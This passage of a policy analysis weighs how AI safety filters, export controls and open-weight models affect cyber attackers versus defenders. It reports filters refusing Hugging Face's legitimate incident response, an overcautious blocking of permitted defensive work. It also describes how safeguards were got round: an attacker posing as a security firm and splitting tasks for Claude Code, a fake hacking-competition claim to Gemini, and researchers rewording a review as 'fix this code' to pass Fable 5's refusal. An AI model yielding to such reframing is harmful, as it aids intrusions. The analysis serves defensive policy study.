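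Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to cope, because its business is built on open models and it had the engineers and machines to start running one during an emergency. When a commenter on the disclosure asked what smaller organisations should do, someone replied that four desktop AI machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Even if that is right, an organisation would have to buy the machines and learn to use them before an attack. A hospital whose only AI tool was a hosted model would have had to read the log by hand. The timing was also lucky, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only about a month earlier.

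It is unclear how much time Hugging Face lost to the filters. The company compared hours with an AI model to days without one, but did not say how long its team spent on the refusals before it switched models. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already stopped the agent and begun its reconstruction with open models when the two companies first spoke. The filters delayed the analysis, but they did not let the agent in or delay its detection. The delay matters because a stolen credential stays dangerous until someone discovers that it was stolen and cancels it.

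The more serious gap in the evidence is that nobody has published how many attackers the same filters turned away that month, or how many of those gave up instead of moving to an open-weight model. Only blocked defenders complain in public, so cases like this one will tend to make filters look worse than they are. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recommends that anyone reviewing a model's release measure separately how much misuse its safeguards deter and how much legitimate work they hinder. The refusal tests measure much of the hindrance, but only the developers hold the records needed to measure deterrence.

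The incident shows that filters can fail defenders during an intrusion, and the tests show that this was not an isolated result. The incident does not show that filters hinder defenders more than attackers, but defenders can prepare before that question is settled. Rob T. Lee, co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writes for the training institute SANS that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". He advises defenders to test an open-weight model before an attack, which assumes that governments will keep letting companies use the Chinese ones.

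## Open-weight models and China's proposed export controls

Hugging Face used an open-weight model from a Chinese company to finish its investigation, but attackers can download such models too. How much losing access to a hosted model hinders attackers therefore depends on how good open-weight models are and whether attackers use them. The American and Chinese governments are both considering rules that would affect what developers can publish.

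### How far published models trail

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. The US Commerce Department's CAISI found it the strongest at cyber work of the open-weight models it had evaluated, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). CAISI combined the results of several benchmarks and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models.

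Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had reserved for Glasswing members in April. On the ExploitBench test, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit from start to finish in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Anthropic also ran both models on 100 other tasks and counted full control-flow hijacks, in which an attacker controls which instructions a program runs next. GLM-5.3 achieved this in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

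These results suggest that Anthropic's head start was shorter than it had expected. In June it warned that rivals would probably catch up within six to twelve months, but less than three months later anyone could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview on both tests. For more than five weeks, until Anthropic opened its Mythos models to independent researchers on 6 October, a criminal with enough hardware could run a model nearly as capable as one that most honest researchers could not get from Anthropic. Those researchers could also download GLM-5.3, which reduced the harm the delay did to them.

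The tests do not show that open-weight models have fully caught up. Anthropic had released the stronger Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November. Both models in Anthropic's comparison also failed more than 85% of the time on ExploitBench, so the test may be too hard to distinguish them well. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber abilities had grown faster than it expected during post-training, when a developer trains a model further on particular tasks. The lag could therefore shrink without anyone planning it.

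If open-weight models stay about four months behind closed ones, defenders have about four months after each new closed model to find and repair the flaws that only it can find. Restricting the model for longer mostly withholds capabilities that attackers can already get elsewhere. A vendor can write a patch in four months, but many organisations would not have installed it by then.

### What attackers have used

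Joshua Saxe, who writes on AI and security, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because dedicated teams monitor those services and block abuse. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he adds that attackers can strip the safety training from an open-weight model and train it further for attacks, which could make it more useful to them than a closed one. He concludes that developers should offer their best cyber capabilities widely through closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly.

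Several cases from 2025 show that attackers do use monitored services:

- In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.
- That November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few. The group had told the model that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and had split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks.
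- Google reported the same month that an attacker had persuaded its Gemini model to help by claiming to be in a hacking competition.

Attackers can also use open-weight models through hosted services. Google found that Russian military hackers had infected Ukrainian computers with malware that used an open-weight model, one of Alibaba's Qwen series, to generate commands. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, probably with stolen access keys, so the hackers avoided both a closed model's filters and the expense of their own hardware. In 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group that had used stolen customer keys to reach its hosted AI models and resold the access. The group's customers made abusive images rather than breaking into computers, but a thief could sell the same access to hackers.

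These cases don't show what share of attackers use each kind of model, because a company can report only the abuse it detects on its own service. When a gang runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine, no AI developer sees the requests. The cases do show that some attackers use monitored models. But they date from before GLM-5.3, when there were probably fewer open-weight models that could run much of a break-in. Attackers may since have moved towards open-weight models, as Saxe expects.

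If strict filters push attackers towards open-weight models, defenders lose sight of them. In 2025 Anthropic could at least close the accounts it found and warn the organisations under attack. Attackers who switch, though, have to use a model several months older and set it up themselves. That is a small burden for a skilled group, but probably a larger one for less skilled criminals, who use hosted models because they are easy to use.

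Saxe also argues that attackers have gained little from AI so far. He says threat research by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, all show that AI mostly improves existing methods, especially reconnaissance and tricking people. He published this on 1 July 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion showed what a model without filters could do. The lack of a surge in AI attacks could mean that attackers had little use for these abilities, in which case the restrictions achieved little, or that the restrictions kept the abilities from them.

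### What an American rule could still reach

Under current BIS rules, a model's weights are no longer subject to export controls once they are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Judging by the powers it already uses, the US government could act at four points.

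| Point of control | Whom the rule would bind | What attackers could do | Effect on a defender who keeps an open-weight model in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to publish | American developers | Download a Chinese model | Fewer American models to choose from |
| Websites that distribute weights | Sites subject to American law, such as Hugging Face | Use a foreign site or share files | Loses the easiest lawful source |
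| Cloud companies that rent out the machines to run a model | American cloud companies | Rent abroad or use stolen accounts | Needs its own hardware |
| Supplies of advanced chips and computing power | Chip exporters and, through them, data centres abroad | Keep using existing models | Keeps existing models, but waits longer for better ones |

Rules at the middle two points would mostly hinder defenders, because banks will obey a download ban that criminals will ignore. Chip controls instead slow the developer, which delays the next model for attackers as well as defenders. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 does this by restricting chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The delay is limited, though. Commerce put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025, and the company still published GLM-5.3 nineteen months later.

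A rule against publishing would also face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The federal appeals court that ruled against the encryption controls in 1999 held that source code was speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. That ruling never became a firm precedent, because the court agreed to rehear the case and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

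That reasoning applies less well to weights than to source code. Weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument, and most people download them to make a machine do something. But researchers also study weights to learn how models work, and publishing them is one way to share scientific results. A court could reasonably decide either way.

Vagle proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights without waiting for the courts to decide. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a government that licenses speech to decide quickly, bring any dispute before a judge promptly, and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The June letter to Anthropic would probably fail that test. The protections would also help defenders, because a university laboratory that wanted to publish a small model for finding flaws would get an answer by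 a known date and could appeal a refusal.

### The defenders' fallback

A defender with no vetted access, or one whose access has just failed, has few options besides an open-weight model. Hugging Face was in that position in July, as were the users who lost their Daybreak Blue access in August. Other organisations need a model on their own machines because they cannot send confidential data to an outside company.

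A serious reply from supporters of limits on open-weight models is that attackers would lose more than defenders if nobody published strong models. Attackers would lose their main unmonitored source, while defenders could still apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. For this to work, vetting would have to admit nearly all legitimate defenders quickly, including independent researchers and foreign companies, and developers everywhere would have to stop publishing strong models. Neither condition held in 2026. Saxe thinks the second is hopeless because it would require the United States and China to cooperate, which they have failed to do on Taiwan, Iran and climate change.

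An American rule alone would leave the leading Chinese models on the internet for attackers. It would also make law-abiding defenders more dependent on those models, unless it forbade them too, in which case defenders would have nothing. Saxe considers this dependence dangerous. He imagines models indirectly controlled by the Chinese government running commands on Western companies' servers, and he wants American developers to publish stronger models of their own. He accepts that this would also help attackers, but considers that the smaller risk. The Chinese government cannot switch off a downloaded copy. The danger would come from hidden behaviour that the developer trained into the model before publishing it.

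### What Announcement No. 48 already requires

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the 2023 version, the catalogue contains a list of technologies that nobody may export under any circumstances and a much longer list of technologies whose export is restricted. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

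The ministries invited comments until 15 November, but one duty applied at once. Their text, in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first on the commerce ministry's online system. This lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters have to register when they

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
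- license it for use abroad;
- pass ownership or control of it to a foreign party.

The ministry can add other cases by notice, much as the US Commerce Department can by letter. Deals begun but not finished by 16 October also count. The exporter must identify both parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) points out that registration is not a licence. It does let the ministry know who is about to receive which technology, a little like the reviews the United States kept when it freed most encryption exports in 2000. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. At least one company therefore treats publishing a model as an export it must register.

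According to Token Runner, the ministries had not published a final catalogue by 28 October. Until they do, the draft's prohibitions and licence requirements are not binding.

### The draft thresholds

The table lists the AI entries that matter most for security work.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Licence | At least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export |
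| Advanced agents | Licence | Splitting a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once, using at least 200 tools |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Licence | Technology for finding flaws in software with AI |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | Technology for writing malware, or altering it, with AI |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited | Models that developers go on to offer as a service |
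| Agents for sensitive systems | Prohibited | Core technology of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government functions |

BIS used the same figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in its abandoned entry of January 2025. The top-ten test is more unusual because a model's legal status would depend on what other companies had released by the day of export, so a Chinese developer's best model could need a licence in March but not in June. *Великая китайская нейростена. Пекин прячет от мира свои лучшие наработки в кибербезе* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site, names Alibaba and Moonshot AI as developers that the rules might affect. The ministries did not name GLM-5.3, any other model or any company.

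The thresholds for large models measure size and general ability, not skill at breaking into computers. A small model trained only to write exploits could fall below all three. Only the two cybersecurity entries, which describe what the technology does, would then cover it.

A commerce ministry spokesperson, in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), justified the entry on malicious code by citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and warned of what might happen if non-state groups obtained the technology. Safety is probably not the only motive. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say updating the catalogue also prevents the outflow of core technologies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the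 proposal to competition with the United States. The spokesperson denied that the proposal targets any country.

### Where defenders stand in the Chinese draft

The spokesperson did not mention an exemption for defensive security work. The cybersecurity entries have the same weakness that caused the American draft of 2015 to fail, because they describe a function that both security testers and intruders use. Suppose a Chinese firm builds a system that writes harmless variants of known malware to check whether a bank's antivirus program catches them. If the ban covers such a system, the firm could not export it to a bank in Singapore at all, but it could export a tool that only finds flaws in the bank's code if it had a licence.

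The draft includes easier procedures for some exports, but none covers a company in the middle of a break-in. The ministry would grant licences automatically, almost as soon as an exporter applied, for open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and certain cases involving Chinese companies' data centres abroad and chip manufacturing. Joint research could cover some work with foreign security teams. Companies would also get extra help with exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for purposes such as building up AI skills. The ministry promised automatic licences for restricted biomedical technology in public health emergencies and humanitarian relief, and it could easily have added an equivalent for responding to cyberattacks.

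The draft treats hosted models the opposite way from the June letter to Anthropic. Foreigners could use a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or an API (the connection through which other programs send requests to a model) without this counting as an export of the model's technology. The ministry would regulate installing a restricted model on machines abroad, but would automatically license lower-risk cases, such as installation on a Chinese company's own cloud. Small versions that run on a user's device would also be exempt from the controls.

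A foreign attacker would therefore lose little, since Chinese services could stay open and the controls would not cover published models. If a foreign hospital wanted a Chinese company to install its best model inside the hospital's network, the company would need a licence. The hospital could use the hosted version instead, but it would have to send its logs to a foreign company. For this kind of private installation, the draft would hinder defenders more than attackers.

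Hugging Face could keep using its method for now, because the ministries would leave technology that is already public outside the controls, and anyone could still download and run GLM-5.3. Access to new releases is less certain. Each one above a threshold would need a licence, and the ministry could stop granting even automatic licences. If it did, attackers and defenders would both be left with models that fell further behind every month. Defenders with vetted access to American models would then pull ahead of attackers, while other defenders would lose the same source of better models as the attackers.

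The draft also doesn't specify how the ban on malware-writing technology applies to general models. Any strong programming model can write malicious code, so a strict reading would bar Chinese developers from publishing one. The ministry probably doesn't intend that, since its spokesperson promised that the vast majority of AI technologies could still leave China freely. A cautious developer might still remove cyber abilities from the published version of a model, or delay publication until officials explained the rule, and foreign defenders would have no say in that decision.

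## How to calculate which side a restriction costs more

Nobody has measured how much the June shutdown or the July filters hurt attackers and defenders, but a simple model can show what we would need to measure. It has three inputs: how much of their ability attackers keep by using substitutes, how much the flaws they find overlap with those defenders find, and what share of the flaws defenders find are repaired in time. The model calculates the number of *usable* flaws, meaning those that attackers have found and defenders have not repaired.

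### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the software that a country depends on contains 1,000 flaws. Defenders find 500 of them with the strongest AI model and 200 without it. Of the flaws they find, they repair 60% in time. Attackers find 300 with the model and 100 without it. The finds are independent, so attackers are as likely to find a flaw that defenders have found as one that defenders have missed.

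With no restriction, defenders repair 300 flaws, or 30% of the total. Because attackers and defenders find flaws independently, those repairs remove 30% of the 300 flaws that attackers find, which leaves 210 usable. The same steps give the other results.

| Who loses the strong model | Attackers find | Defenders find | Share of all flaws repaired | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 500 | 30% | 210 |
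| Both sides | 100 | 200 | 12% | 88 |
| Only defenders | 300 | 200 | 12% | 264 |
| Only attackers (defenders are exempt) | 100 | 500 | 30% | 70 |

Taking the model from attackers alone removes 140 usable flaws, while taking it from defenders alone adds 54. A restriction that fully blocks both sides therefore hurts attackers more, even though defenders lose more finds (300, against the attackers' 200). The exemption is still worth having because it lowers the total from 88 to 70.

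Real restrictions rarely work fully against attackers. Suppose defenders lose the model completely while attackers keep part of what it gave them. Defenders then repair 12% of all flaws, so 88% of the attackers' finds stay usable. Attackers need 239 finds to have 210 usable flaws, the number they had with no restriction. To reach 239, they must keep 139 of the 200 extra finds that the strong model gave them, or about 69%. If they keep more than that, the restriction leaves them with more usable flaws than they had without it.

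In the model, exempting defenders removes this danger. They still repair 30% of all flaws, so attackers have at most 210 usable flaws, however good their substitutes are.

### What attackers keep

Two tests from 2026 suggest that the share attackers keep depends heavily on the kind of flaw. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system. The models were given the source files containing each flaw but not told what was wrong. In four attempts at each flaw, the best model found 65, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62.

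The test made the task easier by pointing each model to the right files. The researchers work for AISLE, where one executive, Jaya Baloo, criticizes limits on AI models. They did not test the strongest models for comparison. Results varied by programming language. One cheap model found all 24 flaws in JavaScript, which many web applications use. In C, the language of much basic internet software, the best model found only 28 of the 45 flaws and the median model found 14.

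In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested models on six harder flaws that public records link to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Each model again received the right files and had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found two flaws, Claude Opus found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. The Opus and Kimi versions dated from 2025, so the test understates the capability of the models attackers could use by late 2026. GLM-5.3, which anyone could download from August, came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

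Attackers can therefore probably keep most of their ability to find flaws in ordinary web applications, but less of it for operating systems. The share they keep also grows with time. Open-weight models trail by about four months. If substitutes closed the gap at a steady pace over that period, attackers would pass the example's 69% mark in less than three months, or sooner if they had jailbreaks or stolen accounts on the first day.

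### Do both sides find the same flaws?

A repair hurts attackers only if they have found the same flaw or would have found it later. If the two sides never found the same flaws, the example would have 300 usable flaws without a restriction and 100 with one, whatever defenders did, so a restriction could not backfire. If both sides instead find the easiest flaws first, every flaw on the shorter list is also on the longer one. Taking the model from defenders alone then raises the number of usable flaws by half, from 120 to 180, compared with about a quarter when the two sides find flaws independently.

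Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this overlap. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, compared more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016 with flaws that other people had made public. Others discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, less than 1% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit and its flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average.

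By those figures, even defenders who repaired everything they found would have removed only about 6% of such a collection in a year. The estimate covers one group and counts only flaws that became public, so it misses any that two groups both kept secret.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used reports to software makers, counting how often two different parties reported the same serious flaw. The revised rate was 12.7% across more than 2,600 flaws. It was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.4% for OpenSSL, an encryption library with just 57 flaws in the sample. The paper's first version gave higher rates for both browsers because it wrongly counted some duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically, as well as repeat reports from one person. A post on the blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) criticised that version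 and suggested that practitioners would accept a rate of 5% a year but distrust one of 20%.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. People who report flaws to vendors often use similar tools on the same products, while Ablon and Bogart thought private exploit developers might look for different flaws in different ways. Herr and colleagues' method also misses any rediscovery reported after the vendor announced the flaw.

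AI appears to have increased the overlap, at least among people who report flaws. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once (Bagnall, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). According to new kernel documentation, several researchers often find such bugs on the same day.

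A member of a security mailing list argued that flaws found by language models should count as already public. Another member, Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat, supported the argument by saying that he had seen independent groups report the same flaw while its details were still secret (Lang, 2026).

These are developers' impressions of a few popular projects, so they are weaker evidence than a count. Tests of the models suggest that overlap is highest for easy flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran the same scans of small JavaScript programs five times. Of the known flaws that a model found at all, 85% turned up in every run, but only 14% of the models' other reports did. Results were less consistent in the harder AISLE test, where a model that found a flaw missed it in at least one of its four attempts 62% of the time. In the AISLE runs where models first wrote themselves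 a briefing on the code, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and all ten missed another 11.

The more defenders and attackers find the same flaws, the stronger the case for giving defenders a strong model, because each repair is more likely to fix a flaw that attackers would have found. But the benefit may come late, because a flaw that only the strongest model can find matters mainly once attackers have an equally strong model.

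In the example, this head start ends when attackers catch up with exempt defenders, and the number of usable flaws rises from 70 back to 210. Early access has a lasting benefit only if defenders used the time to repair more flaws. If they had raised their repair rate from 60% to 80%, attackers would end up with 180 usable flaws instead of 210.

### How many flaws defenders repair in time

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches has the best large set of figures on repair. It covers more than 13,000 organisations and the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations fully repaired 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for the analysis, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*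 (Abbasi, 2026).

The table applies different repair rates to the example, including Verizon's 26%.

| Share of finds repaired in time | Usable flaws, no restriction | Usable flaws, both sides lose the model | Usable flaws, only defenders lose it | Restriction backfires if attackers keep more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 285 | 98 | 294 | 95% of their gain |
| 26% | 261 | 95 | 284 | 88% |
| 60% | 210 | 88 | 264 | 69% |
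| 100% | 150 | 80 | 240 | 44% |

The case for restriction is therefore stronger when defenders repair flaws slowly. Defenders who fix only one in ten of the flaws they find gain little from finding more, so they lose little when a restriction takes the model away. Attackers lose the same amount however many flaws defenders fix. Defenders who fix every flaw they find lose far more, and restricting both sides then backfires even if attackers keep less than half of their gain from the model.

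The same model can also help write patches, so withholding it may slow repair as well as discovery. If losing the model cut the repair rate from 60% to 30%, the share of their gain that attackers must keep for the restriction to backfire would fall from 69% to 62%. The change is small because restricted defenders find few vulnerabilities to repair.

Verizon's figure fits the model only roughly. It covers flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which organisations have the most reason to fix, and it measures whether organisations installed patches, not whether vendors wrote them. It also predates the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws.

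That surge has added to the backlog. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). *Security Stagflation*, by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, says unmanageable queues of reports led to the closure of two bug-reporting programmes, one for the data-transfer tool cURL and the other HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. Anthropic has not published a repair rate for the 10,000 or more serious flaws that Glasswing's members found.

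Attackers have also become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports estimates by Google's threat researchers of the average time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and minus seven days in 2025, so attacks now begin, on average, a week before the patch is released. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and flaws exploited long before a patch can lower it a great deal, so it does not mean that most patches come too late. But when attackers start before the patch is released, even a defender who installs it the same day is too late to stop the first attacks.

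*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes a similar view of the bottleneck. It argues that AI's ability to find flaws helps defenders when they also have trusted access, quick ways to rank the flaws and an effective repair process.

### The outages of November 2026

Defenders can raise the repair rate by hurrying, but hurried patches can break working systems. In mid-November 2026 a series of failures raised this worry, though the evidence connects only some of them to patching. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) lists them:

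- Microsoft's email and workplace services failed worldwide late in the week of 9 November.
- On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November United Airlines had a system failure, and a software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase.
- On 17 November Apple and Marriott had problems with their online services, and an internal NSA network for classified information went offline.

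The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused the outage. It did not say what the fix was for, so the fix may not have been a security patch.

The NSA case has the clearest link. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations rushed to update it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had not come back up as expected after the patching, and he connected the NSA outage to it. The NSA said only that the network had gone offline during "scheduled routine maintenance".

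Officials and security experts told Reuters that faster patching was probably a major factor in the recent disruptions, but said the causes remained unclear. Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a company that sells automated attack testing, said emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change components that many other programs depend on, so a mistake in one can stop services that had no flaw themselves.

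The example leaves out the downtime and delay that patching can cause. A hospital that installs every patch at once may lose its records system for a day, but testing for a month leaves the flaws open in the meantime. Supporters of restrictions can reasonably argue that a head start gives organisations time to test. But when AI developers give defenders a strong model during that time, defenders also find more flaws, and somebody has to write and install the extra patches.

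### What the model leaves out

The example counts only finding and repairing flaws, but defenders can also watch for intruders, as Hugging Face did in July, or divide a network so that someone who breaks into one machine cannot reach the rest. Ablon and Bogart advised defenders to assume that attackers will get in and to design systems that limit the damage. Many attacks also need no software flaw. Exploits began 32% of the intrusions that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), while others began with deceptive phone calls or earlier break-ins. Restricting models that find flaws does little to prevent those other attacks.

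The model also leaves out exploits built from published patches. It treats a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired as no more dangerous than before, but attackers can study a patch to find the flaw. Bagnall argues that language models make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, which matters most for attackers with little skill.

In the example, this could make an exemption for defenders harmful. Suppose attackers lose the strong model and defenders keep it. Attackers have a 10% chance of finding any given flaw themselves. If a defender finds the flaw first, it has a 40% chance of staying open, and attackers may then learn about it from the patch. If they learn about more than one in six of the open flaws they would otherwise have missed, each discovery by a defender leaves attackers better off on average.

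Attackers seem to be well below that level. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. The count misses attacks nobody noticed, and it includes flaws that attackers found without a patch to guide them. The share could also rise as AI makes exploits faster to write, which took the skilled developers in Ablon and Bogart's study a median of 22 days each.

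Bressers' figures also show that some flaws are far more dangerous than others, but the calculation counts them all equally. If defenders could repair the most dangerous flaws first, a repair rate of 26% might prevent far more than 26% of the damage. Counting flaws equally could also understate a restriction's effect if the flaws that only a strong AI model can find are in operating systems, which nearly every organisation runs.

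Finally, as Withers noted, an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose an organisation's software contains ten of the 1,000 flaws, chosen at random. The chance that attackers can use at least one of them is about 91% with no restriction and 60% if both sides lose the strong model. With 50 flaws, the chance is nearly 100% with no restriction and still 99% if both sides lose the model. A restriction that cuts the number of usable flaws by more than half would therefore help a small firm with little software much more than a large bank facing a determined attacker.

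## Exemptions that could preserve defenders' access

In the invented example of 1,000 flaws, exempting defenders from a restriction left attackers with 70 usable flaws, compared with 88 when both sides lost access to the strong model. That result assumes the exemption reaches every defender and admits no attackers, but real exemptions miss some defenders and let in some impostors.

Under an exemption, attackers can pose as defenders to use the strong model, in addition to using substitutes. The table uses the same invented numbers to show the largest share of their gain that attackers can keep, by all routes combined, before the exemption leaves more usable flaws than the ban would. In the last column, defenders find only half of the extra flaws that the model had helped them find.

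| Attackers' share of their gain under a full ban | Limit if the exemption reaches all defenders | Limit if it reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 6% |
| 25% | 44% | 34% |
| 50% | 76% | 61% |
| 69% | 100% | 83% |

An exemption needs strict checks if the ban would otherwise shut attackers out completely, especially if the exemption reaches few defenders. If attackers already have good open-weight models, strict checks protect little and mostly keep defenders out. Developers could therefore check users closely when a model is far ahead of the open-weight ones and relax the checks as those models catch up.

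Speed also matters, because an exemption that takes two weeks to grant is no use during a break-in. So does the cost of checking, because a small firm may not be able to afford the evidence a developer asks for. The table compares seven designs on these four tests.

| Exemption | Defenders it reaches | Speed | How easily attackers can pose as defenders | Who pays for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
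| By activity | Anyone doing the listed work | Immediate | Easily, on a hosted model | The provider, on every request |
| By recipient | Those on the list | Immediate for them; others wait | With difficulty | Whoever keeps the list |
| Identity checks | Applicants who can document their work | Days or weeks | With forged evidence or a stolen account | Developer and applicant |
| Emergency access | Organisations under attack | Hours, if it is to help | Easily, unless someone vouches for the applicant | Developer or whoever vouches |
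| Supervised tools | Potentially most organisations | As long as it takes to buy and install a product | Possible, but they gain less | Security vendors, and customers through the price |
| Local models approved in advance | Those with hardware and staff | Immediate | They have no need to | Each defender |
| Notice, evidence and appeal | All users of the restricted model | Depends on the deadlines | They keep access during any notice period | The government or developer imposing the restriction |

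### Exempting an activity

The 2017 Wassenaar exemptions cover vulnerability disclosure and incident response, regardless of who does the work. They suit exported files because the exporter knows her purpose. A researcher sending exploit notes to a foreign vendor can spend a day checking who the vendor is, and she decides once whether the exemption covers the whole package. If she lies about her purpose, investigators may later trace the notes to the recipient.

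The customer of a hosted model knows the purpose of a request, but the provider has to judge it. The provider must do this within seconds for every request, and may have only the text as evidence. As Hugging Face found in July, the text may not be enough to determine the purpose.

Amazon's test of Fable 5 shows that a filter based on wording can block a plain request for a security check but allow much the same work when the request is worded differently. According to Katie Moussouris's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers asked the model to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the patches. A filter cannot reliably forbid the review and allow the repair, because a model has to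 find a flaw to fix it.

If the June letter had exempted disclosure and incident response, Anthropic would probably still have withdrawn Fable 5. It could not check customers' nationality in real time, and purpose is harder to check than nationality. The exemption could have kept Mythos 5 available to Glasswing members, since Anthropic already knew who they were and had admitted them for defensive work. The exemption would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the filters would still have had to recognise a responder from a log full of attack commands.

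An activity exemption for a hosted model therefore works best with known customers who promise to do only the listed work and whose records the provider can check afterwards. Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, though it concedes that this is a real drawback with customers. A hospital may be unable to let an outside company store its logs, and so could not use an exemption that requires it.

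### Exempting listed recipients

On 26 June, Commerce exempted a list of named American organisations from the Mythos 5 ban. If Howard Lutnick had attached that list to his first letter, those organisations could have avoided losing the model for two weeks. Drawing up the list should not have taken long, because Anthropic knew who its customers were.

A list of trusted countries, like the country groups in licence exception ACE, could also have preserved access for Glasswing members in allied states. It would not have kept Fable 5 available to the public, since Anthropic would still have had to find out where each user came from. The second letter sensibly covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations. Without that provision, a listed bank would have had to keep part of its security team from using the model. Anthropic's foreign staff needed the same exemption from the start,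 because some of them may have been working on the safeguards that worried the government.

An exemption list would have helped Hugging Face in July only if the company had already been on it. The people who compile such lists have to guess who will need help, and a list of power companies and banks would probably leave out a website that hosts AI models.

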